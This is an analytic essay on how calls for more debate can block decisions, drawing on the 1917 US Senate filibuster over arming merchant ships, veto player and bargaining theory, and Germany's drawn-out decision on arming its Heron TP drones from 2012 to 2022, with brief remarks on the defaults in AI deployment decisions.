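# When calls for more debate block decisions on AI and weapons

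## How a call for more debate can block a decision

A legislature can block a decision without voting against it. Some members say the matter needs more discussion, few of their colleagues want to argue against discussion, and the chance to decide passes. Political scientists write about this under headings such as obstruction, gridlock and strategic delay. Strategic delay, the narrowest of these, means asking for more time because the delay itself serves one's aim, whatever the discussion reveals. It is hard to detect from outside because a member who wants time to run out and a member who wants more time to think will say much the same thing and file the same motion.

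Calls for more debate matter for artificial intelligence because public bodies now have to make AI deployment decisions while the technology is changing. An AI deployment decision can mean buying an AI system, such as a drone that finds its own targets; authorising its use, for instance by letting soldiers fire it; releasing a model to the public; or setting conditions on any of these through a law, contract or treaty. A refusal also counts as a decision, but a debate that ends without an answer does not, although it often has the same effect.

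### The armed ships bill of 1917

Senators have prolonged debate to block bills since the United States Senate began. William Maclay, a senator from Pennsylvania, complained in his diary in September 1789 that the Virginians meant to "talk away the time, so that we could not get the bill passed", according to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*. Americans later named the tactic the filibuster, after the pirates who raided Caribbean islands. For more than a century the Senate had no formal way to end a debate that some of its members wanted to continue.

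That changed because of a bill about merchant ships. On 26 February 1917 President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for authority to arm American merchant vessels against German submarines. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 March by 403 votes to 13. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Robert M. La Follette and the “Willful Men” Who Defied Woodrow Wilson* gives the dates that explain how a handful of senators could then stop it. That session of Congress was to end at noon on 4 March. On 2 March Robert La Follette, a Wisconsin Republican who thought the bill would in effect let the president take the country to war, delayed the debate by a day by withholding the unanimous consent the Senate needed to begin at once. On 3 March he and three other Midwestern Republicans used repeated parliamentary manoeuvres to prevent a vote. Seventy-five senators signed a petition to record that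 they would have passed the bill, and eleven did not. The debate was still going on the next morning, and the bill lapsed when the session ended at noon.

La Follette did not have to persuade anyone. He needed about two days, and he needed a fixed end to the session.

Wilson had written in his doctoral dissertation that a representative body ought to "talk much about what it sees", but he now complained of a Senate that "cannot act when its majority is ready for action". On 8 March the senators adopted their first rule for cloture, a vote to end debate. According to the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Rule*, cloture required a two-thirds majority, and each senator could still speak for one more hour before the final vote. Over the next 46 years the Senate managed to invoke cloture five times. In 1975 senators lowered the threshold to three-fifths of the whole membership, which is 60 of today's 100.

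Ending debate on most legislation still takes 60 votes, and obstruction has become much less tiring. As Greene (2026) explains in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, senators no longer have to hold the floor and can simply vote against cloture. Forty-one senators can therefore stop a bill that the other 59 support, though formally they have only asked for the debate to continue. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and disagree among themselves about whether to change the rule. Its defenders in the party argue that the threshold encourages debate and gives the minority some power.

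### Veto players and the win set

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a widely used theory of why some political systems change their policies easily and others hardly at all. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) bases the theory on veto players, the people, parties or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the existing policy, or status quo. The status quo continues unless every veto player agrees to replace it.

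Some veto players are institutional and get their power from a constitution. The American president, House and Senate are the standard example. Others are partisan. In a parliamentary system with a coalition government, each coalition party can usually block a law, because the government would lose its majority without that party. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) counts a country's veto players by starting with the institutions, replacing any chamber that has a stable majority with the parties in that majority, and then removing any player whose position lies between those of the others, a step he calls absorption. For example, a French president adds an obstacle only when the president comes from the camp opposed to the parliamentary majority.

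The win set is the set of proposals that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Suppose a two-party coalition has to decide what its armed forces may do with drones, and the options lie on a line from 0 to 10. At 0, the status quo, the drones stay unarmed. At 10, the forces may arm them and use them without limits. The points in between allow armed drones, with looser conditions at higher numbers. Each party has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it.

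Suppose the status quo is at 0, the first party's ideal point is 8, and the second party's is 3. Each party prefers any point that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. On this line, the first party prefers everything above 0, and the second prefers everything between 0 and 6. The win set is where these ranges overlap, between 0 and 6. Both parties would therefore prefer arming the coalition's drones under fairly strict or middling conditions to keeping the status quo.

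Suppose the second party's ideal point moves to 0. The status quo is now exactly what it wants, so the win set is empty and no redrafting can produce a compromise. If instead a third party with an ideal point of 1 joins the original two, it accepts only points between 0 and 2, and the win set shrinks to that range. A third party at 5 changes nothing, because it lies between 3 and 8 and accepts every point that the other two both accept. Adding veto players can therefore make change harder but never easier, and the effect depends on how far apart they stand. Tsebelis adds each player's internal cohesion as a further factor.

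A supermajority rule, like an extra veto player, makes policy harder to change. Tsebelis argues that because of the filibuster, any significant bill in the American Senate needs votes from the minority party, so government is in practice divided even when one party holds the presidency and both chambers. He uses this to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws under unified government as under divided government.

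The win set is the range of possible deals. Which deal the parties reach depends largely on agenda control, the power to decide whether and when a proposal comes to a vote, which usually goes with the power to choose the proposal. If the party at 8 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer something just under 6, the most its partner will accept. If the party at 3 makes the offer, it will offer 3. The government mostly holds agenda control in parliamentary systems, and the legislature does in presidential ones.

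Veto players are not inherently good or bad. Tsebelis points out that anyone who likes the status quo will like the obstacles to changing it, and he says he is surprised by how often people overlook this.

### Why a party waits

The drone example leaves out time, so it can't explain why real coalitions often postpone such decisions. A coalition with ideal points at 8 and 3 has a wide range of deals that would leave both parties better off, and the basic theory predicts that it will accept one of them without delay.

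Two sides may put off a decision until after an election if each expects to be in a strong position afterwards. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, imagine two people, Ann and Bob, dividing a dollar. A future event will settle how strong each of them is, and each expects to have a claim to three-quarters of the dollar afterwards, so at least one of them is too optimistic. If a dollar then is worth slightly more than two-thirds of a dollar now, Ann values waiting at more than two-thirds of three-quarters, which is more than half a dollar, and so does Bob. No split gives both of them more than half, so they wait, even though waiting loses almost a third of the dollar's value.

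Simsek and Yildiz use the American tax cuts of 2001 as an example. House Republicans were reluctant to bargain with President Bill Clinton in late 1999, after he had vetoed their first proposal, because they hoped to win the presidency. They won it and passed a sweeping tax cut soon afterwards. Mayhew's count of important laws fits this pattern. Between 1947 and 1990, Congress enacted on average 25 percent fewer of them in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one.

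In the drone coalition, the party at 3 is strongly tempted to refuse a deal if its partner controls the agenda. An offer of just under 6 leaves it barely better off than unarmed drones do, so it loses almost nothing by refusing, and it may get 3 if it leads the next government.

Concern about voters can also make deals harder to reach. The political scientist Steffen Ganghof doubts that parties accept every deal that improves policy a little, because a party may lose votes by helping its rival to get things done. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, expresses this as a sacrifice ratio, which is the largest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. In the plain theory the ratio is 1. If the ratio is 0.6 for both drone parties, the party at 3 will move at most 1.8 steps from its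 ideal point, to 4.8, and the party at 8 will move at most 4.8 steps, to 3.2. The range of possible deals shrinks from six steps to 1.6. If the ratio falls below about 0.45 for both, no deal is possible, and the parties will keep the unarmed drones even though both want armed ones under some conditions.

A party may also put off a vote to hide a split. Tsebelis treats a party as a single point near the centre of its members, but a party at 3 on a policy scale may have one wing at 0, another at 6, and a leader in the middle who would accept a deal at 4. A vote on that deal would set the wings against each other in public, so the leader can support the policy in principle and still be glad to avoid the vote.

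A party may also prolong a debate in the hope of wearing the other side down, which economists model as a war of attrition. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) took the idea from biology, where two animals fight over a prize until one gives up, and applied it to governments that let debt and inflation run on although everybody agrees the policy has to end. The groups disagree about who will pay for ending it. Each knows what the delay costs it but can only guess what it costs the other. A group holds out as long as one more day costs less than the chance that the other side gives in that day, multiplied by the gain from winning. If a day costs 1 and winning is worth 50 more than losing, a group should keep going while it puts the daily chance of a surrender above 2 percent. Each day without a surrender is evidence that the opponent can hold out for longer, so the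 estimate drops until one side concedes, often on terms it had earlier refused. Raymond Poincaré's 1926 programme, which stabilised the franc, closely resembled one he had put forward in 1924.

In this model, the expected delay is longer when the burden will fall more unequally, and when institutions adapt to the damage and make it easier to bear. But the model assumes that both sides suffer from the delay. A party whose ideal point is 0 suffers nothing while the drones stay unarmed, so a partner who hopes to outlast it will lose.

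Senate majorities normally used to beat filibusters by wearing the minority down. Gregory Wawro, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Senate's rules committee in 2010 that between 1917 and 1975, majorities short of two-thirds could generally still change policy if they cared more than the minority did, because they could exhaust it. Civil rights bills were the main exception. Delaying a bill took effort then, which separated the senators who felt strongly from those who did not.

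Some theorists think politicians obstruct bills and force votes they will lose because the time this takes shows voters what they care about. In 2021 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, brought an election reform bill to the Senate with 50 votes behind it. Republicans filibustered, and Democrats forced a cloture vote that everyone knew they would lose. Gibbs (2024), in *Senators use obstructions like the filibuster to signal policy priorities*, explains such episodes as messages to each party's own voters. In his model the majority decides whether to introduce a bill, the opposition decides whether to filibuster it, and the majority then either drops the bill or forces a vote that it will lose. Each step uses up time that the party could have spent on something else. Voters cannot see a party's true priorities, so they judge them by what it gave up. Patty (2016), in *Signaling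 through Obstruction*, makes a similar argument about individual legislators who obstruct measures that are bound to pass.

Voters therefore learn nothing from obstruction that takes no effort. Gibbs argues that reformers who want to make senators stand and talk again would make filibusters harder, but might also make them better advertisements. Koger, in *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*, blames much of the present deadlock on how easily a minority can block a bill and on a majority that often finds it easier to pose than to legislate. But Dion, Boehmke and colleagues (2016), in *The Filibuster as a War of Attrition*, found some evidence from how long filibusters last that they conveyed information in the past and still do.

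A coalition partner can delay a decision with little effort by saying "let us discuss it further". The request takes no floor time, displaces no other bill and requires no formal right of veto. In *Limited Obstruction*, Fong and Krehbiel (2018) use a formal model to show that a modest right to delay, without any right to block, gives its holder considerable influence over which policies go forward, provided that making policy takes time and time is short.

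### What the data show, and what they cannot

There is some evidence that veto players slow legislation, but it is patchy. The most useful study for coalition governments, Däubler's *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, follows individual welfare bills through the parliaments of Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. Bills from the governing parties' own members or parliamentary groups took longer when the coalition had more parties and when those parties were further apart. They also took longer when the opposition had a majority in a second chamber whose consent was required. The study found none of these effects for cabinet bills. Almost 96 percent of cabinet bills became law, compared with about 25 percent of the governing parties' own.

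Cabinets may settle their disputes before a bill reaches parliament. Some proposals may also never become cabinet bills because coalition partners cannot agree on them. A study that measures delay from a bill's arrival in parliament would leave out these proposals, so its data may be missing the longest delays.

Däubler reports that earlier researchers reached different answers. Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg found that in Germany and the Netherlands bills took longer on subjects that divided the coalition. Rolf Becker and Thomas Saalfeld found no delay from veto players, but they assumed that government bills and private members' bills behave alike, an assumption that Däubler's results contradict. *Who Adjusts and When?*, by the economists Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), examined a large sample of countries that needed to reduce deficits or inflation. It found that governments acted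 sooner in a crisis, at the start of a new term and when the executive faced fewer constraints. All three findings fit the models of delay, especially the second, since a new government is furthest from the next election.

In his own test, on labour laws in Europe, Tsebelis found that the most ideologically mixed government produced on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. Ganghof objected that four unusual governments account for most of that result. Three of them had very long terms, which gave them more time to pass laws, and without the four the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

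Ganghof's main objection is that researchers cannot observe a party's preferences directly. They infer them from behaviour, often the very behaviour they want to explain, so there is in his words "a permanent threat of circularity". An analyst with enough freedom in assigning preferences can produce a veto player explanation for nearly anything. In the drone example, a party calls for more debate and no vote takes place. The analyst puts its ideal point at 0, computes an empty win set and declares the delay explained. But the only evidence for the 0 was the delay, and a party at 3 that was waiting for an election would have caused the same delay. The analyst needs independent evidence, such as an earlier vote or a manifesto, and even that may be too coarse. Researchers commonly rely on expert scores that place parties on a general left-right scale, which are a poor guide to a party's position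 on a particular tax rate, let alone a particular weapon.

The theory also holds preferences fixed during bargaining. Ganghof accepts this as a reasonable simplification but shows its limits. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts as large as those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain, although they had not favoured lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof thinks the most likely explanation is that finance ministers changed their minds about what high rates would achieve. Members of parliament can also change their minds in a debate on weapons, and a party may sincerely ask for discussion because it does not yet know what its position is. Veto player theory cannot represent that party. The theory is useful for identifying who can block a decision, but it should not be used alone to establish why they did.

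### Who gains when nobody decides

The default outcome is what happens if no decision has been made by the time one is necessary. It is usually the status quo, in which case delay has the same result as refusal. But in the summer of 2011, the American government was about to run out of borrowing authority, and without a new law the Treasury faced default on 3 August. Party leaders reached a deal on 31 July, and Congress passed it on 2 August. Simsek and Yildiz cite this as an example of the deadline effect, the tendency of negotiators to settle at the last minute. Neither side could gain by negotiating past the deadline, because a Treasury default was worse for both than a compromise.

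AI deployment decisions mostly lack that feature. Their defaults suit somebody, but who that is depends on the kind of decision. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

| Decision | If nobody decides | Who gains from further discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy or arm a drone | The armed forces go without the weapon | Opponents of the weapon |
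| Whether to limit autonomous weapons by treaty | States develop and use them under existing law | States that want a free hand |
| Whether to set conditions on a frontier model that needs no permit | The developer releases it when it chooses | The developer |
| Whether to grant a permit for a frontier model that needs one | The model stays unreleased | People who want it held back |

A call for more debate helps whoever prefers the default, meaning what happens if no decision is made. It helps opponents of a weapon in a parliament that must approve it, and opponents of a rule about weapons at a conference that must agree on it. A government that wants armed drones but no limits on autonomous ones has good reason to push for a quick decision at home and ask for more discussion abroad. We therefore can't judge people who ask for more time without first knowing the default.

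The effects of the default can also change while debate continues. A policy of having no rule on autonomous weapons stays the same, but the unregulated weapons get better. A party that was content with this policy when the talks began may find a few years later that it permits far more than the party had in mind.

People who delay a decision may also be wrong about what will happen if no decision is made. Wilson told Congress on 26 February 1917 that he had "no doubt" he already had the authority to arm the ships and was asking only to have Congress behind him. When the filibuster succeeded, he ordered the ships armed anyway. He cited an 1819 anti-piracy law, which the Senate foreign relations committee had earlier concluded did not cover the case. The legal dispute became moot a month later, when the United States declared war on Germany. La Follette had objected that the bill would give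 the president a power that belonged to Congress, but after the bill was blocked, Wilson used that power without Congress's approval.

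## Germany's armed drones and how the decision was postponed, 2012 to 2022

From December 2013 to December 2021, a coalition split over armed drones governed Germany, much like the hypothetical coalition with one party at 8 and the other at 3. The Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) wanted armed drones, and their partners, the Social Democrats (SPD), disagreed among themselves. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, had only the Heron 1, an unarmed Israeli reconnaissance drone that it flew in Afghanistan from 2010 and in Mali from 2016.

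Germany's defence minister asked for armed drones in 2012, and the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved the missiles in April 2022. The committee never voted down a purchase in between. The coalition took the matter off the agenda in 2017 and leased drones without weapons in 2018. In December 2020 the committee did not receive the document it needed to hold a vote.

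### A request and a first postponement, 2012 to 2017

Thomas de Maizière, a Christian Democrat, made the request as minister. *The Latecomer*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, dates the German debate from that request. De Maizière called armed drones "ethically neutral", and Berlin's Social Democrats (SPD) were still objecting to the phrase nine years later in *Für eine verantwortungsvolle Rüstungspolitik* (2021), a motion on responsible arms policy.

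Opponents organised quickly, founding a network called the Drone Campaign in 2013. According to *We Won* (Mottern, 2020), a campaigner's account, several leading Social Democrats (SPD) signed its first appeal, and more than a hundred peace, scientific and religious groups eventually joined. The SPD's national executive also decided against armed drones in 2013, according to DL21 (2020), a forum of the party's left wing. That decision is useful evidence of the party's position because it came before the delay and so was not made to justify it.

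At first the SPD could not block a decision because it was in opposition. De Maizière's Christian Democrats governed with the Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal party, until the FDP lost all its seats in the September 2013 election. The Christian Democrats then formed a coalition with the SPD, which could now block a decision on drones. In their coalition agreement, the two sides promised to examine "carefully" all questions of law, security policy and ethics before buying new kinds of weapon, and named drones with combat abilities as the main example. The clause, reproduced in Pletsch (2020), *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen*, a talk to members of the SPD left, contains no deadline.

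In 2014 the Bundestag's defence committee held a public hearing on the legal and ethical aspects of armed drones. That year Ursula von der Leyen, de Maizière's successor, repeated the request and proposed that the Bundeswehr lease the Heron TP, a larger Israeli drone that can carry missiles, until European companies had developed a drone of their own. The ministry was choosing a drone to carry weapons from the start. Its 2020 report, *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte*, gives the option of a weapon with a small explosive charge as a main reason for choosing the Heron TP.

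The lease reached the budget committee on 21 June 2017, three months before a general election, as one of 30 defence requests. Christine Lambrecht, an SPD member of parliament, announced that the committee would postpone all 30 because her party needed more time for consultations. Eckhardt Rehberg of the CDU contradicted her within hours, according to Reuters' *Germany Is Delaying a Decision to Lease Israeli Military Drones* (2017). He said only seven requests, including the drone lease, would wait, and only until the following week.

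The Social Democrats had one good reason to wait. The American manufacturer General Atomics, which had lost the contract, was challenging the choice in a Düsseldorf court, and that month the court had put the deal on hold again. Some SPD members wanted to hear the final ruling first, which would have given the delay a clear end.

But the SPD had a second objection, which no court could settle. According to Pletsch's chronology, the party did not want to buy munitions for the Heron TP, so the coalition's parliamentary groups took the item off the agenda. The following week passed without a decision. In the Bundestag document *Geplante Bewaffnung der in Israel stationierten deutschen Kampfdrohnen*, which answers questions from members of parliament, the government confirmed that neither the budget committee nor the defence committee had completed its work on the lease on 28 June. The SPD then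 entered the election campaign opposing the lease.

### The lease of 2018 and its condition

The same parties formed another coalition in March 2018, and this time they agreed that the government would lease the Heron TP and the Bundestag would decide separately on weapons "after detailed assessment under international law, constitutional law and ethics". The government would send the Bundestag a separate proposal to prepare that decision. Before any future purchase of drones that could be armed, the government would also have to settle the principles for using them.

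The clause named the subjects of the assessment but set no end date and no criteria for completing it. It also did not specify who would carry out the assessment, or whether a hearing, a report or a plenary debate would count. Either party could therefore say at any time that the assessment had not been detailed enough, and nobody could use the text to prove it wrong. These terms were unfavorable to the Christian Democrats, who wanted the weapons, though they may have been the only terms available.

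On 13 June 2018 the budget committee approved the lease, at a cost of €895 million according to DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones* (2018). The contract covered five drones, with an option on two more, and the Bundeswehr would station them at an Israeli air base near Tel Aviv. The committee attached a conditional resolution (*Maßgabebeschluss*), which approves spending subject to binding conditions. According to an opposition motion, the Bundestag's *Keine Bewaffnung von Drohnen* (2020), the resolution required the Bundestag to decide later on both the weapons and the matching training for soldiers.

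The lease was in what veto player theory calls the win set, the options that every party whose agreement is needed prefers to the status quo. The Christian Democrats got a drone that could carry missiles, and the SPD accepted it because it would be leased without them. The Greens, then in opposition, thought the SPD had given up more than it admitted. Tobias Lindner, a Green member of the budget committee, pointed out that the plan included €50 million for preparing the drones to carry weapons. He called the promised debate "a farce" because he thought the contract had already settled the matter. It did not settle it for the next four years, because the money made the drones easier to arm but gave nobody the power to bring the decision to a vote.

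### The debate of 2020

The coalition promised an assessment in March 2018, but the defence ministry did not hold its first event for it until May 2020, more than two years later. In the final report of a party working group, the SPD later blamed a years-long blockade in the ministry (SPD 2021). The criticism is fair for this period, because a Christian Democrat headed the ministry throughout and the government was responsible for preparing the proposal.

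Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, the third Christian Democratic defence minister to consider armed drones, reopened the question in late 2019 after visiting German troops in Kunduz, Afghanistan. From 11 May to 3 June 2020 her ministry (BMVg) ran a series of events under the name #DrohnenDebatte2020. Because of the pandemic, it streamed the events online and published answers to viewers' questions. One participant asked whether parliament would decide before the next election, since armed drones might scare off voters. In its published answers, the ministry replied that parliament was free in its decisions and that the ministry could not predict a date.

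On 2 July 2020 SPD politicians set out six conditions in a letter to their colleagues. The government would have to rule out extrajudicial killings and fully automated weapons, publish a binding concept for using the drones, and station the crews in the country of deployment. The Bundestag would have to name armed drones expressly in the mandate for each mission, and the crews would have to receive psychological care. The next day the ministry sent its report to the Bundestag, with attached principles that covered much of this list. In the report, the ministry described the debate as broad and inclusive and presented the findings as a basis for the coming decision.

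The ministry's report also contains a timetable. The first stage was to make the drones technically able to carry weapons. Once parliament had agreed, the ministry would buy the missiles and train the crews. The last stage was extra training for a particular mission, which the Bundestag would have to authorise separately, as it must for any armed deployment abroad. The ministry expected initial readiness to take at least a year and full readiness at least two. Parliament could therefore have approved the missiles and still kept them out of a given mission.

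The SPD asked for one more step, a public expert hearing in the defence committee, which took place on 5 October 2020. Afterwards the party's members on that committee came out in favour of arming the drones. Observers on both sides now expected approval. The RUSI commentary describes the SPD as one step away from it, and Frey (2021), who opposes the weapons, warned in *Kampfdrohnen* that the Bundestag would probably agree before the end of its term.

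Meanwhile, resistance was growing in the SPD outside the committee. On 31 October a conference of the Berlin SPD adopted a motion that rejected armed drones on principle and called for an international ban (Zimmermann and Budweg 2020, *Militärische Drohnen einschränken*). The party's branch in Baden-Württemberg, its organisation for older members and the DL21 forum also opposed arming the drones, and opponents sent the parliamentary group a letter with a list of signatures. These groups were not asking for more information. They had already decided against armed drones, while the specialists in parliament had decided in favour.

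### How a submission reaches the budget committee

The German defence ministry may not sign a contract worth more than €25 million until the Bundestag's budget committee has approved it. The ministry prepares the contract and drafts a request for approval, known as a €25 million submission, which it sends to the finance ministry. The finance ministry then puts the submission before the committee under its own name. The committee can approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions.

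The finance ministry submits military purchases to the committee, as the committee's published agendas show. Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, an agenda from November 2025, lists a purchase of military radios under the heading "submission of the Federal Ministry of Finance". A Bundestag agenda from December 2025 lists an order for headsets with ear protection under the same heading. In BMVg's *Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*, the defence minister Boris Pistorius counted 40 submissions in a single year, for contracts worth more than €26 billion.

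The finance ministry can keep a contract from being approved by holding back its submission, because the committee cannot approve a contract without one. This power is easy to miss because the ministry handles 40 submissions a year, which makes its part look like a formality. The finance minister needs no majority to hold a submission back. Committee members who support the contract then get no chance to vote for it, and those who oppose it don't have to say so.

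### December 2020

The defence ministry drafted the submission for the missiles in November 2020, reportedly at the request of Fritz Felgentreu, the SPD parliamentary group's defence spokesman. It had also prepared the purchase contract, according to DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020), and it hoped for approval before Christmas. The SPD had at first indicated it would agree.

Norbert Walter-Borjans, one of the party's two leaders, then said that there had not been enough debate. Rolf Mützenich, who led the SPD's group in parliament, took the same line. The finance ministry, headed by Olaf Scholz, the SPD's candidate for chancellor in the coming election, did not pass the submission on to the budget committee, so no vote on the missiles took place. The major news reports concentrated on the party's refusal and left out the finance ministry's part. In *German government at odds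 over armed drones*, a report for the news agency AFP, Foulkes (2021) reports that the vote was put off indefinitely after the two SPD leaders spoke out. The ministry's role explains how a few people could prevent the vote so quickly.

Walter-Borjans objected that the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, and that the Bundestag had not discussed the matter enough. According to World BEYOND War's *German Government Coalition In Turmoil* (2020), a campaigners' account, Mützenich told his parliamentary group that the debate required by the coalition agreement had not yet taken place. He wanted a comprehensive ethical debate on "automated killing" and complained that military people dominated the discussion while doctors and church representatives were not heard. He also said that half of all Germans opposed such weapons.

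Walter-Borjans's claim that drones turn defence into killing by joystick is, if true, a reason to refuse them however much they are discussed. His other claim, that the Bundestag had not discussed them enough, is, if true, a reason to wait, but it should come with some idea of how much discussion would be enough. Mützenich came closer to this when he named the people he wanted to hear. Neither leader set a date, though Walter-Borjans said that nobody would settle the matter "during this parliamentary term", which would end with the election of September 2021.

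Felgentreu resigned as defence spokesman in protest. He had supported arming the drones (Carnegie Endowment, 2021) and had spent the autumn preparing for approval. His deputy, Siemtje Möller, a first-term member of parliament, replaced him, according to the foreign policy magazine IP Quarterly. Eva Högl, a fellow Social Democrat and the Bundestag's commissioner for the armed forces, also disagreed with the party's leaders. She said that armed drones made soldiers on the ground safer, provided the Bundestag set clear rules for them and supervised their use.

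Kramp-Karrenbauer accused the SPD, her coalition partner, of "cowardice". Henning Otte, the CDU's defence spokesman, and other conservatives said the SPD was courting left-wing voters before the election. André Wüstner, the head of the soldiers' association, complained of years of discussion about "five, I stress, five armed drones".

Tobias Lindner's criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan, because his party opposed the weapons. In early December, during the debate on the defence budget, he said that everyone had already made their arguments. He told the Social Democrats that they could be for or against arming the drones, but they had to pick a side. In the same debate, the FDP tried to force a decision with a motion, *Entschließungsantrag* (Klein, Dürr and colleagues, 2020), which called on the Bundestag to arm the Heron TP quickly and to demand a progress report by 31 January 2021.

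The Christian Democrats, the FDP and the far-right AfD all favoured armed drones, and together they had won 420 of the 709 seats in the Bundestag in 2017. But the Christian Democrats governed with the SPD, and the two partners had agreed, as German coalitions normally do, not to vote against each other, so the SPD could block the policy with only 153 seats.

The evidence suggests that the SPD leaders did not want to decide on armed drones in December 2020, though it does not show that they meant to end the project. Asking for more debate let the party avoid a vote that would have set its defence specialists against several of its branches nine months before an election. *Stakes as High as Drones Fly*, an analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes opposition to arming drones as part of how the party was rebuilding its identity under a more left-wing leadership.

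### What the SPD did with the extra time

Four months later the budget committee approved German participation in the Eurodrone, a large drone that Germany is developing with France, Italy and Spain. According to the campaign network No to NATO (2021), the Bundeswehr planned to buy 21, with deliveries from 2028, and to equip them with guided bombs. In a Bundestag motion, *Keine Beteiligung an der Entwicklung einer bewaffnungsfähigen Eurodrohne*, the Left Party demanded that Germany stay out because the aircraft could carry weapons. The SPD still accepted the project. In December 2020 it had already agreed to a defence budget that included money for the Eurodrone, which led DW to conclude that German combat drones were only a matter of time.

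The SPD refused missiles that the Bundeswehr could have used within a year or two but accepted an aircraft that would not arrive for seven years. A party firmly at 0 on the drone scale would have refused both. The SPD may also have been influenced by the work the Eurodrone brought to German factories and by the three allied governments waiting on Germany, but its choices fit a party that objected mainly to deciding now.

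On 15 March 2021 the SPD's executive set up a working group on armed drones and asked it for a recommendation. Herta Däubler-Gmelin, a former justice minister, chaired it. The other 12 members included Möller, several more members of parliament, an officer from the soldiers' association, a professor of international law and researchers on peace and arms control. Mützenich had said that doctors and church representatives were missing from the ministry's debate, but no member of the new group was listed as either. The executive justified the group partly by arguing that Azerbaijan's large-scale use of armed drones against Armenia in the autumn of 2020 raised questions that the earlier debate had not covered.

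The group met five times. Its fourth meeting was on 7 September 2021, before the general election on 26 September, and it adopted its report at the fifth, on 12 October. The SPD therefore had no answer on armed drones during the campaign but had one in time for the coalition talks.

The group's recommendation was that Germany could consider arming its drones to protect soldiers on missions abroad, provided it met strict conditions. Two members declined to support even that. The conditions were essentially the six that SPD politicians had circulated in July 2020.

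### Approval in 2022

The SPD won the election narrowly and formed a government with the Greens and the FDP, with Scholz as chancellor. The coalition agreement of November 2021 allowed the purchase of armed drones under certain conditions, but many Social Democrats still did not accept this. At the SPD's congress on 11 December, just after the government took office, the youth wing attacked the clause and got the party executive to discuss the question again, according to the newspaper reports in Rassbach's *Presseberichte über die Debatte über Bewaffnung von Drohnen*. Sebastian Roloff, a Bavarian member of parliament, considered the matter completely open.

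Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Six weeks later the three governing parties agreed to buy the missiles, and on 6 April the defence and budget committees approved the plan, according to a Bundeswehr announcement quoted in Jennings (2022). The plan was to buy 140 missiles, 60 for training and 80 for operations, for about €152 million. Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022) names the Israeli state company Rafael as the supplier. The cost was about 2 percent of the €7.7 billion the ministry spent on military procurement in 2021 (BMVg 2022). A draft resolution for the budget committee allowed combat use only with parliament's express approval, a condition the SPD had demanded since July 2020.

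The table lists the parties that had to agree at each point.

| Date | Proposal | Parties that had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The minister's call for armed drones | Christian Democrats, FDP | No purchase before the 2013 election |
| June 2017 | Lease of drones able to carry weapons | Christian Democrats (for), SPD (against before the election) | Off the agenda |
| June 2018 | The same lease, without weapons | Christian Democrats (for), SPD (for, on a condition) | Approved |
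| December 2020 | Missiles for the leased drones | Christian Democrats (for), SPD (divided, leaders against) | No vote |
| April 2021 | Development of the Eurodrone | Christian Democrats (for), SPD (for) | Approved |
| April 2022 | Missiles for the leased drones | SPD, Greens, FDP (all for, on conditions) | Approved |

The number of veto players rose from two in December 2020 to three in April 2022, so it does not explain the approval. Judging by the parties' 2020 positions, the new coalition looked less likely to approve the plan than the old one. The FDP replaced the Christian Democrats as the party in favour, the SPD stayed, and the Greens, who had been firm opponents, joined. Since the plan was approved, the SPD and the Greens must have changed their positions.

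The change of government made approval politically easier for the SPD. In December 2020, approval would have given a Christian Democratic minister a success shortly before an election. In 2022 the chancellor and the defence minister were both Social Democrats, and the next regular election was more than three years away. The working group had also set out conditions under which the party could agree without repudiating its earlier doubts. Supporters of arming the drones had also gained control of the agenda. The new finance minister, FDP leader Christian Lindner (no relation of the Green Tobias Lindner), had signed the December 2020 motion to arm the drones quickly. Overt Defense's *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement* (2022) reports that Karsten Klein, the first name on that motion, explained the purchase to the press as a matter of "responsibility towards our soldiers".

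Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably cut short the new round of discussion that the SPD's congress had just demanded, but it cannot have produced the conditional yes to armed drones, which the three parties had written into their coalition agreement three months earlier. Most of the press credited the war with the decision. Bloomberg counted it as part of the wider shift in German defence policy after the invasion, and AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) described a country shaken into building up its defences. Yet a Heron TP would have been of little use against Russia. Anja Dahlmann, a drone expert at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, had told DW in 2020 that an enemy with air defences would shoot down such slow aircraft very quickly. The Bundeswehr itself presented the purchase as protection for soldiers on missions abroad, the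 same argument it had been making for years.

On 1 June 2022, the new defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, told the Bundestag that politicians had dragged out important decisions for far too long, and she gave the arming of the drones as one example (Bundesregierung, *Bulletin Nr. 72-3*, 2022). In June 2017, Lambrecht had announced that her party needed more time.

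## What the German drone debate achieved and what it cost

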